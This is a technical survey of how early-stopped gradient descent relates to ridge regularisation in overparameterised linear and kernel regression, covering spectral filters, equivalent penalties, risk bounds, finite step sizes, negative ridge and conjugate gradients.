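# Early stopping and the regularisation path in overparameterised models

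## The two paths and the question of how they relate

Early stopping halts training before the model has fitted the training data as closely as it could. It is meant to limit overfitting, the loss of accuracy on new data that comes from fitting accidents of the training sample. Methods with this purpose are called regularisation, and the most common explicit form adds a penalty on the size of the model's weights to the training objective. Early stopping uses no penalty, but in many models it gives nearly the same result, because gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, passes close to the models that a steadily weakening penalty would produce. This resemblance has attracted most attention in overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit any labels on their training set. Counting parameters gives no useful guarantee of accuracy for such models, so theorists have looked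 to the size of the weights instead.

### Gradient descent in linear regression

Take $n$ training examples, each with an input $x_i$ of $p$ numbers and a real-valued label $y_i$. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels as a vector $y$. A linear model with weights $\beta$ predicts $x^\top\beta$, and its training error under squared loss is

$$\hat L(\beta)=\frac1n\|y-X\beta\|_2^2 .$$

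The risk $L(\beta)$, or test error, is the expected squared error on a fresh example from the same distribution. Suppose the labels follow $y=x^\top\beta^*+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ is independent of the input and has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$L(\beta)=\sigma^2+\mathbb E\big[(x^\top(\beta-\beta^*))^2\big].$$

No predictor can have a risk below $\sigma^2$, which is the noise floor.

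Gradient descent from zero starts at $\beta^{(0)}=0$ and repeats

$$\beta^{(k)}=\beta^{(k-1)}+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}X^\top\big(y-X\beta^{(k-1)}\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size. (Strictly this is descent on half the training error, which only changes the unit of time.) If the step shrinks towards zero while the total time $t=k\varepsilon$ stays fixed, the iterates approach the solution of a differential equation, gradient flow:

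$$\dot\beta(t)=\frac1n X^\top\big(y-X\beta(t)\big),\qquad \beta(0)=0 .$$

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, work with the flow because it has an exact solution. They extend their results to gradient descent using a standard bound on the distance between the two, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$ but grows exponentially with training time. The optimisation path is the curve that $\beta(t)$ follows as $t$ runs from zero to infinity, and early stopping picks one point on it.

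### Penalty and constraint

Ridge regression minimises $\hat L(\beta)+\lambda\|\beta\|_2^2$ for some $\lambda>0$, and its solution is $(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. As $\lambda$ falls from infinity to zero, this solution traces the regularisation path. The norm-constrained estimator is the model with the lowest training error among those with $\|\beta\|_2\le R$, where $R$ is an explicit limit set by the user.

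The penalty and the limit trace the same curve when the loss is convex. Take a ridge solution $\beta_\lambda$ and let $R$ be its norm. Because $\beta_\lambda$ minimises the penalised objective, every other $\beta$ satisfies

$$\hat L(\beta_\lambda)\le \hat L(\beta)+\lambda\big(\|\beta\|_2^2-R^2\big).$$

If $\|\beta\|_2\le R$, the last term is zero or negative, so $\beta$ cannot have a lower training error than $\beta_\lambda$. Every ridge solution is therefore the norm-constrained estimator whose bound equals the solution's own norm. This half of the argument does not use convexity.

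The converse, that every constrained estimator is also a ridge solution, does need convexity. If $R$ is positive and smaller than the norm of every minimiser of the training error, the constrained estimator must lie on the sphere $\|\beta\|_2=R$, because a constrained minimiser strictly inside the ball would, by convexity, also be an unconstrained one. At that point the downhill direction of the loss must point straight outwards; otherwise a small move along the sphere or into the ball would lower the training error. So $\nabla\hat L(\beta)=-2\lambda\beta$ for some $\lambda>0$, which means the gradient of the penalised objective vanishes. Convexity guarantees that such a point is a global minimum, and therefore a ridge solution. If the loss is not convex, the point could be a saddle or only a local minimum, and a sweep over $\lambda$ could miss it.

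*Near-Interpolators* (Wang, Sonthalia and Hu, 2024) describes the same curve in another way, as the weights of smallest norm whose training error is at most $\tau$. Each interior point on the regularisation path thus has a penalty $\lambda$, a norm $R$ and a training error $\tau$. The conversion between them depends on the sample, so a fixed $\lambda$ gives a different norm on every fresh draw of the data. This matters for any guarantee stated in terms of the norm.

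### Where the paths end

When $p$ exceeds $n$ and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors are interpolators, meaning that they have zero training error. Gradient descent from zero converges to a particular interpolator because of the form of its updates. Each step adds a multiple of $X^\top(y-X\beta)$, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the iterates stay in the span of those inputs.

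That span contains exactly one interpolator, $\hat\beta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$. Any other has the form $\hat\beta+v$ with $Xv=0$, so $v$ is orthogonal to every training input, and by Pythagoras

$$\|\hat\beta+v\|_2^2=\|\hat\beta\|_2^2+\|v\|_2^2 .$$

Gradient descent from zero therefore converges to the minimum-norm interpolator if its steps are small enough. With a single training example $x=(1,2)$ and label 5, the interpolators form the line $\beta_1+2\beta_2=5$, and descent from zero moves straight to $(1,2)$, whose squared norm is 5. Descent from $(3,0)$ would end at $(3.4,\,0.8)$, whose squared norm is 12.2.

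In *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a smooth convex loss whose minimisers form an affine set (such as a point, line or plane), gradient descent with suitably small steps converges to the minimiser nearest its starting point. This generalises the least-squares result, which they call folklore.

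Ridge solutions also lie in the span of the inputs, and they approach the same minimum-norm interpolator as $\lambda$ goes to zero. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* (2025) defines ridge at $\lambda=0$ as this limit. In least squares, the two paths therefore share both ends, zero and $\hat\beta$, and can differ only in between. Convexity alone does not guarantee that the paths end at the same point. Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar, in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths* (2018), construct a convex function of two variables on which gradient flow and the penalised solutions end at different minimisers.

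### From weights to functions

A linear model can represent complicated functions if a fixed map $\varphi$ first turns each input into a long list of features, possibly an infinite one. The model is then $f(x)=\langle\beta,\varphi(x)\rangle$. The span argument keeps the computation finite: gradient descent from zero only produces weights of the form $\beta=\sum_i a_i\varphi(x_i)$, so

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,k(x_i,x),\qquad k(x,x')=\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(x')\rangle .$$

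The function $k$ is the kernel, and $n$ coefficients describe the model however many features there are. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) starts from the kernel itself. Each kernel determines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. By the representer theorem, a least-squares fit in that space can be restricted to combinations of the $n$ functions $k(x_i,\cdot)$.

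If $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, the squared norm of the weights becomes $a^\top Ka$, a squared norm on the function. Kernel ridge regression penalises this quantity, and the kernel determines which properties of the function are penalised. On the unit interval, $k(x,x')=\min\{x,x'\}$ gives a space of Lipschitz functions, which may have kinks, while the Gaussian kernel gives infinitely differentiable ones. Gradient flow on the weights becomes $\dot a=(y-Ka)/n$, so each coefficient changes in proportion to the model's current error on its own example. Apart from the unit of time, this is the equation that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, call kernel gradient flow. Plain gradient flow on the coefficients $a$ would slow down much more in directions where $K$ has small eigenvalues. When $K$ is positive definite,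 kernel gradient flow ends at an interpolator. The same equation governs very wide neural networks in the approximation where the kernel stays fixed during training.

To illustrate why one might stop early, Raskutti and colleagues fitted 100 noisy observations of a function with a single kink, using each of the two kernels above. The prediction error reached its minimum by about the twentieth iteration and then rose as descent began to fit the noise.

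### Near-interpolators

A near-interpolator is a regression model whose training error is positive but below the noise floor $\sigma^2$. It fits the training data more closely than the true function does, since the true function's average squared error on that data is about $\sigma^2$.

Such models arise even in a case simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose $p=n$ and each input has its own weight, scaled so that $X^\top X/n$ is the identity. Let the noiseless labels have mean square 3 and the noise have variance 1. Each prediction is then the training label multiplied by a factor $c$, where $c=1-e^{-t}$ for gradient flow and $c=1/(1+\lambda)$ for ridge, so the two paths coincide in this case. The expected training error is $4(1-c)^2$, and the expected squared error on fresh labels at the same inputs is $1+3(1-c)^2+c^2$.

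| Fraction fitted, $c$ | Time $t$ | Penalty $\lambda$ | Training error | Error on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.84 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best stopping time leaves a training error of 0.25, a quarter of the noise floor. Stopping when the training error reaches the noise floor would be too early, and no better than interpolating.

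The table also shows why near-interpolators are hard to analyse with learning theory. With a noise floor of 1, a model with training error 0.25 has a risk at least 0.75 higher than its training error, however large the sample size $n$. A useful bound on this gap must therefore be close to the correct positive value rather than shrink to zero, and an extra factor of two can make the bound useless.

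### How the resemblance came to light

In the 1970s, applied mathematicians handled ill-posed linear problems, in which small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution, by stopping Landweber iteration early. Landweber iteration is gradient descent on least squares. Ali and colleagues trace this use of early stopping to a 1974 paper by Strand, and its use in neural networks to Morgan and Bourlard in 1989. The usual justification was an informal argument that each further step reduces bias and increases variance. According to Raskutti and colleagues, little theory supported it before the 1990s. Much of the theory that followed concerned boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many weak ones in turn, so that the number of rounds acts as training time. Bühlmann and Yu proved in 2003 that boosting with squared loss attains optimal error rates if it stops at the right round, but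 their rule for choosing the round required knowledge that cannot be obtained from the data.

A separate line of work compared algorithms with penalties. *An algorithmic view of ℓ2 regularization and some path-following algorithms* (2021) credits Frank and Friedman (1993) with noting that ridge regression resembles partial least squares, which is equivalent to conjugate gradient descent on squared loss. In *Gradient Directed Regularization*, Friedman and Popescu (2004) plotted whole paths for an example with two inputs of unit variance, a covariance of 0.9 and a least-squares solution of $(2,1)$. The paths of ridge, gradient descent and partial least squares nearly overlap, separating slightly where regularisation is weak. Suggala and colleagues date this observation to 2003. The path of the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, follows a different course.

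In this example, when the two weights on the gradient-flow path add up to 2.55, they are 1.32 and 1.23. The ridge solution with the same sum has weights of 1.39 and 1.16, and the lasso solution has 1.78 and 0.78. Gradient descent pulls the weights of correlated inputs together slightly more than ridge does, as Friedman and Popescu also noted. They found similar agreement between the paths with ten variables at three levels of correlation. However, they only plotted chosen cases, and did not bound how far apart the paths could be in others or prove a theorem about risk.

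### The question left open in 2021

A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between risk and training error for every model in a set at once. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved such a bound for linear regression with Gaussian data, taking as the set all interpolators with norm at most $B$. It is sharp enough to account for benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and its risk still approaches the noise floor. An early-stopped model, however, is not an interpolator. In their discussion they proposed extending the analysis to low-norm near-interpolators, which amounts to finding the size of

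$$\sup\big\{L(\beta):\ \|\beta\|_2\le B,\ \hat L(\beta)\le\tau\big\}$$

as $B$ and $\tau$ both grow. This, they suggested, could explain early stopping more precisely "by connecting the optimization path with the regularization path".

The proposal needs a sharp bound on that supremum and a proof that stopped gradient descent has a norm little larger than that of the ridge solution with the same training error. The ridge solution has, by definition, the smallest norm possible at that error. Given both results, a slightly larger $B$ would cover the stopped model without further analysis of the training dynamics. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021) took up the bound within months in *Optimistic Rates*, remarking that limited numerical precision alone rules out a training error of exactly zero.

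Later work has made the plan look harder. Wang and colleagues showed that when the eigenvalues of the input covariance decay as a power law, the norm of ridge near-interpolators grows so fast with $n$ that existing norm-based bounds become loose. Knowing that the paths are close may also not be enough to compare the two methods in practice. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite recent analyses in which optimally stopped gradient descent and optimally tuned ridge have different risks.

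Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Exact formulas describe both paths completely, but only for squared loss. General inequalities cover every smooth convex loss, but only up to constant factors. Risk theorems compare the two methods by their error on new data, under assumptions about the noise and the signal. High-dimensional limits, in which $n$ and $p$ grow together, give the exact risk of near-interpolators for particular models of the data. Uniform bounds hold for any model of a given norm and training error, however it was trained, so they may be loose for the one that gradient descent finds. Experiments can test networks that none of the theorems cover, but they cannot establish how far a pattern extends beyond the cases tried.

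## Exact formulas for least squares and kernel regression

### Two filters

With squared loss, gradient flow is a linear differential equation, and a change of coordinates splits it into equations with one unknown each. The symmetric matrix $X^\top X/n$ has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_p$ with eigenvalues $s_1\ge\dots\ge s_p\ge0$, where $s_i$ is the mean square of the training inputs' coordinates along $v_i$. The data determine the weight along $v_i$ well when $s_i$ is large, but a little noise in the labels can change that weight a great deal when $s_i$ is small.

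Write $b_i=v_i^\top\beta$ for the weight along $v_i$, and let $c_i=v_i^\top X^\top y/n$. Gradient flow from zero becomes

$$\dot b_i(t)=c_i-s_i\,b_i(t),\qquad b_i(0)=0,$$

with solution

$$b_i(t)=\big(1-e^{-ts_i}\big)\,\frac{c_i}{s_i}.$$

In the same coordinates the ridge solution is

$$b_i=\frac{c_i}{s_i+\lambda}=\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\cdot\frac{c_i}{s_i}.$$

The common factor $c_i/s_i$ is the weight that unregularised least squares gives to direction $v_i$. In the overparameterised case, this least-squares solution is the minimum-norm interpolator. If $s_i=0$, every training input is orthogonal to $v_i$, so $c_i=0$ and both methods give $v_i$ zero weight.

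Each method therefore multiplies the least-squares fit in each direction by a fraction that depends only on the eigenvalue and one tuning parameter. That fraction, as a function of $s$, is the method's spectral filter:

$$f_{\text{flow}}(s)=1-e^{-ts},\qquad f_{\text{ridge}}(s)=\frac{s}{s+\lambda}.$$

Ali and colleagues credit Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) with pointing out that early-stopped gradient descent, like ridge regression, is a filter of this kind.

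Kernel regression has the same two filters. Under kernel gradient flow, the vector of training predictions $Ka$ changes at the rate $K(y-Ka)/n$. Along an eigenvector of $K/n$ with eigenvalue $s$, gradient flow has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-ts}$ of the labels by time $t$, while kernel ridge regression fits a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$. The nonzero eigenvalues of $K/n$ are those of $X^\top X/n$ when the rows of $X$ are the kernel's feature vectors, so everything below also applies to kernels, even with infinitely many features.

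The two filters agree at an eigenvalue $s$ only if $\lambda=s/(e^{ts}-1)$. A single $\lambda$ can satisfy this for every nonzero eigenvalue only when they are all equal, as in the hand-worked example of the previous section. Otherwise, gradient flow separates strong directions from weak ones more sharply than ridge does. This explains the small gap in Friedman and Popescu's example of two inputs with covariance 0.9. Its eigenvalues are 1.9, for the sum of the two weights, and 0.1, for their difference. At $t=1$, gradient flow keeps 85% of the sum and 9.5% of the difference. The ridge penalty that also keeps 85% of the sum is about 0.34, and it keeps 23% of the difference, so gradient descent leaves the two weights closer together.

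### Why the penalty corresponds to 1/t

With $\lambda=1/t$, the ridge filter becomes $ts/(1+ts)$, so both filters depend only on the product $ts$. When $ts$ is small, gradient flow keeps about $ts-(ts)^2/2$ and ridge about $ts-(ts)^2$, and the two agree to first order. When $ts$ is large, gradient flow leaves a fraction $e^{-ts}$ unfitted, which soon becomes negligible, while ridge leaves about $1/(ts)$. For $t=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$:

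| Eigenvalue $s$ | $ts$ | Gradient flow keeps | Ridge keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

The match has a simple geometric reason. Setting the gradient of the ridge objective to zero gives

$$\beta_\lambda=\frac1\lambda\cdot\frac1n X^\top(y-X\beta_\lambda).$$

The right-hand side is a single step from the origin with step size $1/\lambda$, using the negative gradient at the endpoint. Gradient flow run for time $t=1/\lambda$ instead follows the negative gradient as it changes. Since the gradient in each direction shrinks as the fit improves, gradient flow gets further than a step that uses the final, smallest gradient throughout.

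Splitting the time $t$ into $k$ such steps gives iterated ridge regression, which fits ridge with penalty $k/t$ and then repeatedly fits the residuals in the same way, for $k$ rounds in total. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) lists its filter, $1-(1+ts/k)^{-k}$, beside the other two. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) notes that this filter tends to the gradient-flow filter as $k$ grows. At $ts=1$, it equals 0.500 for $k=1$, 0.556 for $k=2$ and 0.614 for $k=10$, compared with 0.632 for gradient flow.

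Another exact identity links the methods through random stopping times. Suppose the stopping time $T$ is random, with an exponential distribution of mean $1/\lambda$. The average gradient-flow filter is then

$$\mathbb E\big[1-e^{-sT}\big]=1-\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+s}=\frac{s}{s+\lambda},$$

which is exactly the ridge filter. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, attributes this identity to Tibshirani (2022) and gives it a physical form. If gradient flow runs forever but returns to zero at random moments, at a rate of $\lambda$ per unit of time, the long-run average of its weights is the ridge solution. No single run settles there. The identity also shows why gradient flow fits more than ridge at $\lambda=1/t$: since $1-e^{-sT}$ is concave in $T$, its value at the average time is at least its average value.

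Other reset rules give other filters, which Jolakoski used to test whether a filter's shape matters once its strength is well tuned. One simulation had 80 training examples with 120 features, and the signal lay entirely in two high-variance directions. Tuned ridge had a test error of 2.322. The filter for resets at fixed intervals, which suppresses low-variance directions more than ridge does, had an error of 2.250, and a hard cutoff that discards them had 2.129. This design favours sharp filters, and he expects ridge to do better when much of the signal lies in low-variance directions.

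### The penalty that reproduces early stopping

Instead of looking for one penalty that approximates gradient flow, one can give each direction its own penalty $q$ and ask which values reproduce it exactly. Solving $s/(s+q)=1-e^{-ts}$ gives

$$q(s)=\frac{s}{e^{ts}-1}.$$

As $s$ tends to zero, $q$ tends to $1/t$. At $t=10$, the penalty is 0.095 for $s=0.01$, 0.058 for $s=0.1$ and only 0.00005 for $s=1$. Early stopping thus penalises weak directions about as much as ridge does at $\lambda=1/t$, and strong directions hardly at all. Ali and colleagues state the result in matrix form. At every time $t>0$, gradient flow is the unique minimiser of

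$$\frac1n\|y-X\beta\|_2^2+\beta^\top Q_t\beta,$$

where $Q_t$ has eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $q(s_i)$. Penalties of this form, with a matrix in place of a single number, define generalised ridge regression.

The matrix $Q_t$ depends on the training inputs but not the labels, so new inputs change the penalty. In Bayesian terms, ridge is the best estimator when the noise is Gaussian and the true weights have a Gaussian prior with the same variance in every direction. Gradient flow is the best estimator when the prior variance in direction $v_i$ is instead $\sigma^2/(nq(s_i))$. At $t=10$, this variance is about 2,000 times as large for $s=1$ as for $s=0.01$. Early stopping therefore works well when the signal lies mostly along the directions where the inputs vary most.

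Early stopping resembles ridge with penalty $1/t$ because its equivalent penalty never exceeds $1/t$ and is close to it wherever $ts$ is small. Where $ts$ is large, the equivalent penalty is much smaller than $1/t$, but both are small relative to $s$, so both methods fit most of the signal there. The existence of an equivalent penalty is not enough to show this resemblance, since any filter $f$ with values between 0 and 1 has one, given by $q=s(1-f)/f$.

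### Bounding the error of gradient flow by that of ridge

The filters also allow a direct comparison of accuracy. Hold the inputs fixed in the linear model $y=X\beta^*+\xi$, with uncorrelated noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares weight $c_i/s_i$ then equals the true weight $\beta^*_i=v_i^\top\beta^*$ plus an error of variance $\sigma^2/(ns_i)$. A filter that keeps a fraction $f_i$ has an expected squared error in this direction of

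$$(1-f_i)^2(\beta_i^*)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{f_i^2}{s_i}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the signal the filter removes, and the second is the variance, which comes from the noise it lets through. Summing over directions gives the estimation error $\mathbb E\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_2^2$.

Ali and colleagues bound each term at $\lambda=1/t$ with one inequality. Write $u=ts_i$. Gradient flow leaves out a fraction $e^{-u}$ of the signal and ridge leaves out $1/(1+u)$. Since $e^u\ge1+u$,

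$$e^{-u}\le\frac1{1+u},$$

and the bias of gradient flow is never larger. For the variance, the ratio of the two filters is

$$\frac{1-e^{-u}}{u/(1+u)}\le1.2985,$$

where the constant is the numerical maximum, which occurs near $u=1.79$. The variance depends on the square of the filter, so it is at most 1.6862 times as large under gradient flow. Adding the two terms and summing over directions gives

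$$\mathbb E\|\hat\beta_{\text{flow}}(t)-\beta^*\|_2^2\le1.6862\;\mathbb E\|\hat\beta_{\text{ridge}}(1/t)-\beta^*\|_2^2$$

for every $t$, every $\beta^*$ and every input matrix, including those with more features than examples. The same factor applies to the in-sample prediction error, $\frac1n\mathbb E\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\|_2^2$, because this only multiplies each direction's term by $s_i$.

Ridge has no matching guarantee. With no noise and $ts=10$, gradient flow leaves a squared bias of about $2\times10^{-9}$ of the signal, while ridge leaves 0.8%. The factor of 1.69 is pessimistic for gradient flow, because the risk ratio can approach it only if the error comes almost entirely from noise and the eigenvalues are close to $1.79/t$.

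Some of the gap arises because setting $\lambda=1/t$ pairs points with different norms on the two paths. In the previous section's hand-worked example, gradient flow at $t=3$ keeps 95% of the fit while ridge at $\lambda=1/3$ keeps 75%, and gradient flow's prediction error is 1.21 times as large as ridge's. At $t=1.39$ the ratio is 0.87. The two paths coincide in this example, so comparing them at equal norm would always give a ratio of 1.

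Ali and colleagues saw the same effect when they evaluated the exact formulas on simulated inputs. With 500 examples and 1,000 independent Gaussian features, the estimation error of gradient flow was at most 1.2164 times that of ridge when they set $\lambda=1/t$, and at most 1.0050 times when they compared models of equal norm. They also tried correlated, heavy-tailed and binary features, and a case with fewer features than examples. Across all these settings, the largest ratios were 1.4158 with $\lambda=1/t$ and 1.0371 at equal norm. They had no theory to explain the closer agreement at equal norm.

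### The norm of an early-stopped model

The two inequalities also supply, for squared loss, the comparison of norms at equal training error that the 2021 proposal of Koehler and colleagues needs. At $\lambda=1/t$, gradient flow keeps at least as much as ridge in every direction, so its training error is no higher. It keeps at most 1.2985 times as much, so its norm is at most 1.2985 times the ridge norm. To bring ridge down to the training error of gradient flow, one must lower the penalty, or at least not raise it, and a lower penalty never reduces the norm. Hence

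$$\|\hat\beta_{\text{flow}}\|_2\le1.2985\,\|\hat\beta_{\text{ridge}}\|_2$$

when the two models have equal training error. This holds for any labels and needs no assumption about noise. The squared norm can be up to 1.69 times the smallest possible, which may still be too much for a guarantee that has to be accurate to within a small factor.

### Error on new inputs and at the best tuning

The proof does not extend directly to the risk on fresh inputs, where the squared bias is $\beta^{*\top}M\Sigma M\beta^*$. Here $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$, and $M$ multiplies the component of $\beta^*$ along each eigenvector of $X^\top X/n$ by the fraction not yet fitted. Since $\Sigma$ generally has different eigenvectors from $X^\top X/n$, errors in these directions can add up or cancel. A method with smaller bias in every direction can therefore have a larger total squared bias if less of its bias cancels.

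Ali and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over a spherical prior, under which the coordinates of $\beta^*$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance $r^2/p$. The cross terms vanish on average, and the factor of 1.6862 applies again, now to the excess risk (the risk minus the noise floor). They left the case of a fixed $\beta^*$ open. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025), Wu, Bartlett and colleagues later proved a comparison with an unspecified constant for random inputs, under further assumptions.

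The same prior gives a sharper comparison when each method has its best tuning. Let $\alpha=r^2n/(\sigma^2p)$, which measures the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The average error in a direction with eigenvalue $s$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[\alpha(1-f)^2+\frac{f^2}{s}\Big],$$

and its minimum is at $f=\alpha s/(1+\alpha s)$. This is ridge with $\lambda=1/\alpha$, so a single penalty is optimal in every direction at once and no stopping time can do better on average. Gradient flow stopped at $t=\alpha$ misses the optimal filter by $1/(1+x)-e^{-x}$, where $x=\alpha s$. Substituting this into the error formula multiplies the minimum by

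$$1+\frac{\big(1-(1+x)e^{-x}\big)^2}{x}\le1.2147 .$$

When both are optimally tuned, the error of gradient flow is therefore between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge, for estimation error, in-sample prediction error and excess risk alike. In the simulation with 1,000 features, the minimum estimation error of gradient flow was 1.0036 times that of ridge.

The lower limit of 1 depends on the prior, which spreads the signal evenly over all directions and so makes ridge optimal by construction. Ridge is not better in general. When most of the signal lies in strong directions, its error can exceed that of early stopping by much more than a constant factor, because ridge approaches a complete fit slowly in those directions, an effect called saturation.

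### Finite steps and negative penalties

Practical training takes steps of finite size, which often change over time. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, derive the filter for any sequence of step sizes $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_T$. Each step multiplies the unfitted fraction in a direction by $1-\eta_ks$, so after $T$ steps from zero gradient descent keeps

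$$f(s)=1-\Phi(s),\qquad \Phi(s)=\prod_{k=1}^{T}(1-\eta_ks).$$

When the steps are small, $\Phi(s)$ is close to $e^{-ts}$ with $t=\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T$, so the sum of the step sizes acts as the training time. Twenty steps of size 0.5 keep 0.642 of the fit at $s=0.1$, against 0.632 for gradient flow at $t=10$. For a constant step $\varepsilon$ no larger than $1/s_1$, the two filters differ by at most $\varepsilon s/2$ however long training lasts, whereas the general bound from the previous section grows exponentially with time.

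If the step sizes have a finite sum, gradient descent never reaches an interpolator. With steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, training forever leaves the model roughly where gradient flow would be at $t=1$.

The equivalence with generalised ridge survives too. The penalty that reproduces $T$ steps of descent is

$$q(s)=\frac{s\,\Phi(s)}{1-\Phi(s)},$$

provided that $\Phi(s)\ne1$ in every direction with $s>0$. Sonthalia and colleagues also prove a partial converse: a single step from zero reaches the ridge solution exactly if the step size in each eigen-direction is $1/(s+\lambda)$. They offer this as a comparison between the methods and not as a way to train.

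Large steps can make the penalty negative. With $s=1$ and a step size of 1.5, the first step takes the weight to 1.5 times its least-squares value, so $\Phi=-0.5$ and the penalty is $q=-1/3$. A second step brings the weight back to 0.75 times that value, and the penalty becomes $+1/3$. As long as every step is smaller than $2/s_1$, $\Phi$ stays below 1 and the penalised objective still has a minimum in each direction with $s>0$.

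Earlier work found that the best ridge penalty can be negative when $p>n$. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (Zhao, 2026) explains why. Many weak directions together act like a ridge penalty on the strong ones, so even the minimum-norm interpolator underestimates the signal. Correcting this requires filter values above 1, which neither ordinary ridge nor gradient flow can provide.

A negative penalty $-\nu$ has the filter $s/(s-\nu)$, which magnifies directions with small eigenvalues the most, and $\nu$ must be smaller than the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. When $p>n$, the objective has no minimum over all weight vectors, because the penalty term decreases without bound along directions that the data do not constrain. Zhao therefore restricts the problem to the span of the training inputs.

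He also proposes running gradient flow with the negative penalty and stopping it early, which gives the filter

$$f(s)=\frac{s}{s-\nu}\Big(1-e^{-(s-\nu)t}\Big).$$

This stays finite even where $s=\nu$. With $\nu=0.05$ and $t=10$, it equals 1.053 at $s=1$, 0.787 at $s=0.1$ and 0.123 at $s=0.01$, so it magnifies only the strongest of the three directions. Training indefinitely with the same penalty would diverge in the weakest direction. In a Gaussian model with a few strong directions of variance $\lambda_h$ and many weak ones of variance $\lambda_T$, Zhao proves under explicit conditions that the stopped method has an excess risk of order $\lambda_T/\lambda_h$. Every stable negative ridge penalty has an excess risk of at least order $\sqrt{\lambda_T/\lambda_h}$. In this model, early stopping reaches solutions that no single ridge penalty of either sign can match.

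### Conjugate gradients

Conjugate gradient descent minimises the same squared loss in far fewer steps, and the Python library scikit-learn uses it by default for ridge regression on sparse inputs. The filter of conjugate gradient descent is harder to analyse because it depends on the labels.

After $k$ steps of size $\varepsilon$, ordinary gradient descent leaves a fraction $(1-\varepsilon s)^k$ of the fit undone. This is a polynomial in $s$ of degree $k$ that equals 1 at $s=0$, and the step size fixes it before anyone looks at the labels. Conjugate gradients instead leave a fraction $R_k(s)$, where $R_k$ is the polynomial of this type that gives the lowest training error on the actual labels:

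$$R_k=\arg\min_{P}\ \sum_iP(s_i)^2w_i .$$

Here $w_i$ is the squared size of the labels' component in direction $i$. Suppose there are two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. If the labels have equal components in both, so that $w=(1,1)$, the first step keeps 1.09 times the fit in the strong direction and 0.109 times the fit in the weak one. If the inputs stay the same but the labels change so that $w=(0.01,1)$, these factors become 5.5 and 0.55.

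This breaks the earlier proof in two ways. Bias and variance no longer separate, because the filter is correlated with the noise in the labels. The filter can also take values outside the range from 0 to 1, as it does here, so no simple inequality holds at every eigenvalue.

Hucker, Reiß and Stark, in *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression*, get round both problems by using the polynomial only up to its first zero. Below that point it satisfies

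$$1-\rho s\le R_k(s)\le e^{-\rho s},\qquad \rho=|R_k'(0)| .$$

The unfitted fraction under gradient flow is $e^{-ts}$, whose slope at zero has size $t$. So $\rho$, which can be computed during training, acts as the training time of conjugate gradients. The paper's main theorem bounds the error of conjugate gradients at the point where $\rho=2t$ by a constant times the error of gradient flow at time $t$. Interpolating between whole steps ensures that such a point exists.

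For unpenalised least squares, the in-sample prediction error of conjugate gradients at its best stopping point is at most $25.9(1+C)$ times that of gradient flow at its best stopping time, and at most $43.7(1+C)$ times that of ridge at its best penalty. The comparison excludes only very short training times and very large penalties. $C$ depends on how the eigenvalues decay. It stays bounded if the $i$-th eigenvalue falls like $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, or geometrically, but it can grow with $p$ when $a<1$. The result carries over to fresh inputs with high probability if the effective number of directions is small compared with $n$.

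The constants are too large to predict which method will do better on a given problem, and the methods' errors were much closer in the examples that Hucker and colleagues tried. In a simulated penalised problem with 400 examples, 500 features and 20 strong directions, conjugate gradients had a slightly higher minimum error than gradient descent and ridge. On gene-expression data for riboflavin production, with 50 training examples and 142 features, conjugate gradients did slightly better than both. Conjugate gradients needed far fewer steps in each case. Hucker and colleagues doubt that a general bound holds in the other direction, since a method whose filter depends on the labels can find a signal in directions that gradient flow would suppress.

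### Beyond squared loss and fixed features

All these derivations require the gradient to be linear in the weights and the matrix $X^\top X/n$ to stay fixed during training. With logistic loss, the corresponding matrix weights each example by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current predicted probability of its label. The matrix therefore changes during training and so, in general, do its eigenvectors. Progress in one direction then affects progress in the others, and there is no closed formula to compare with the penalised solution.

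In a neural network, the features also change during training, unless the kernel stays nearly constant, as can happen when the initial weights have a large variance. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest extending their formula to two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, by first finding the eigenvalues of the features that the first layer learned. They describe joint training of both layers as an open problem.

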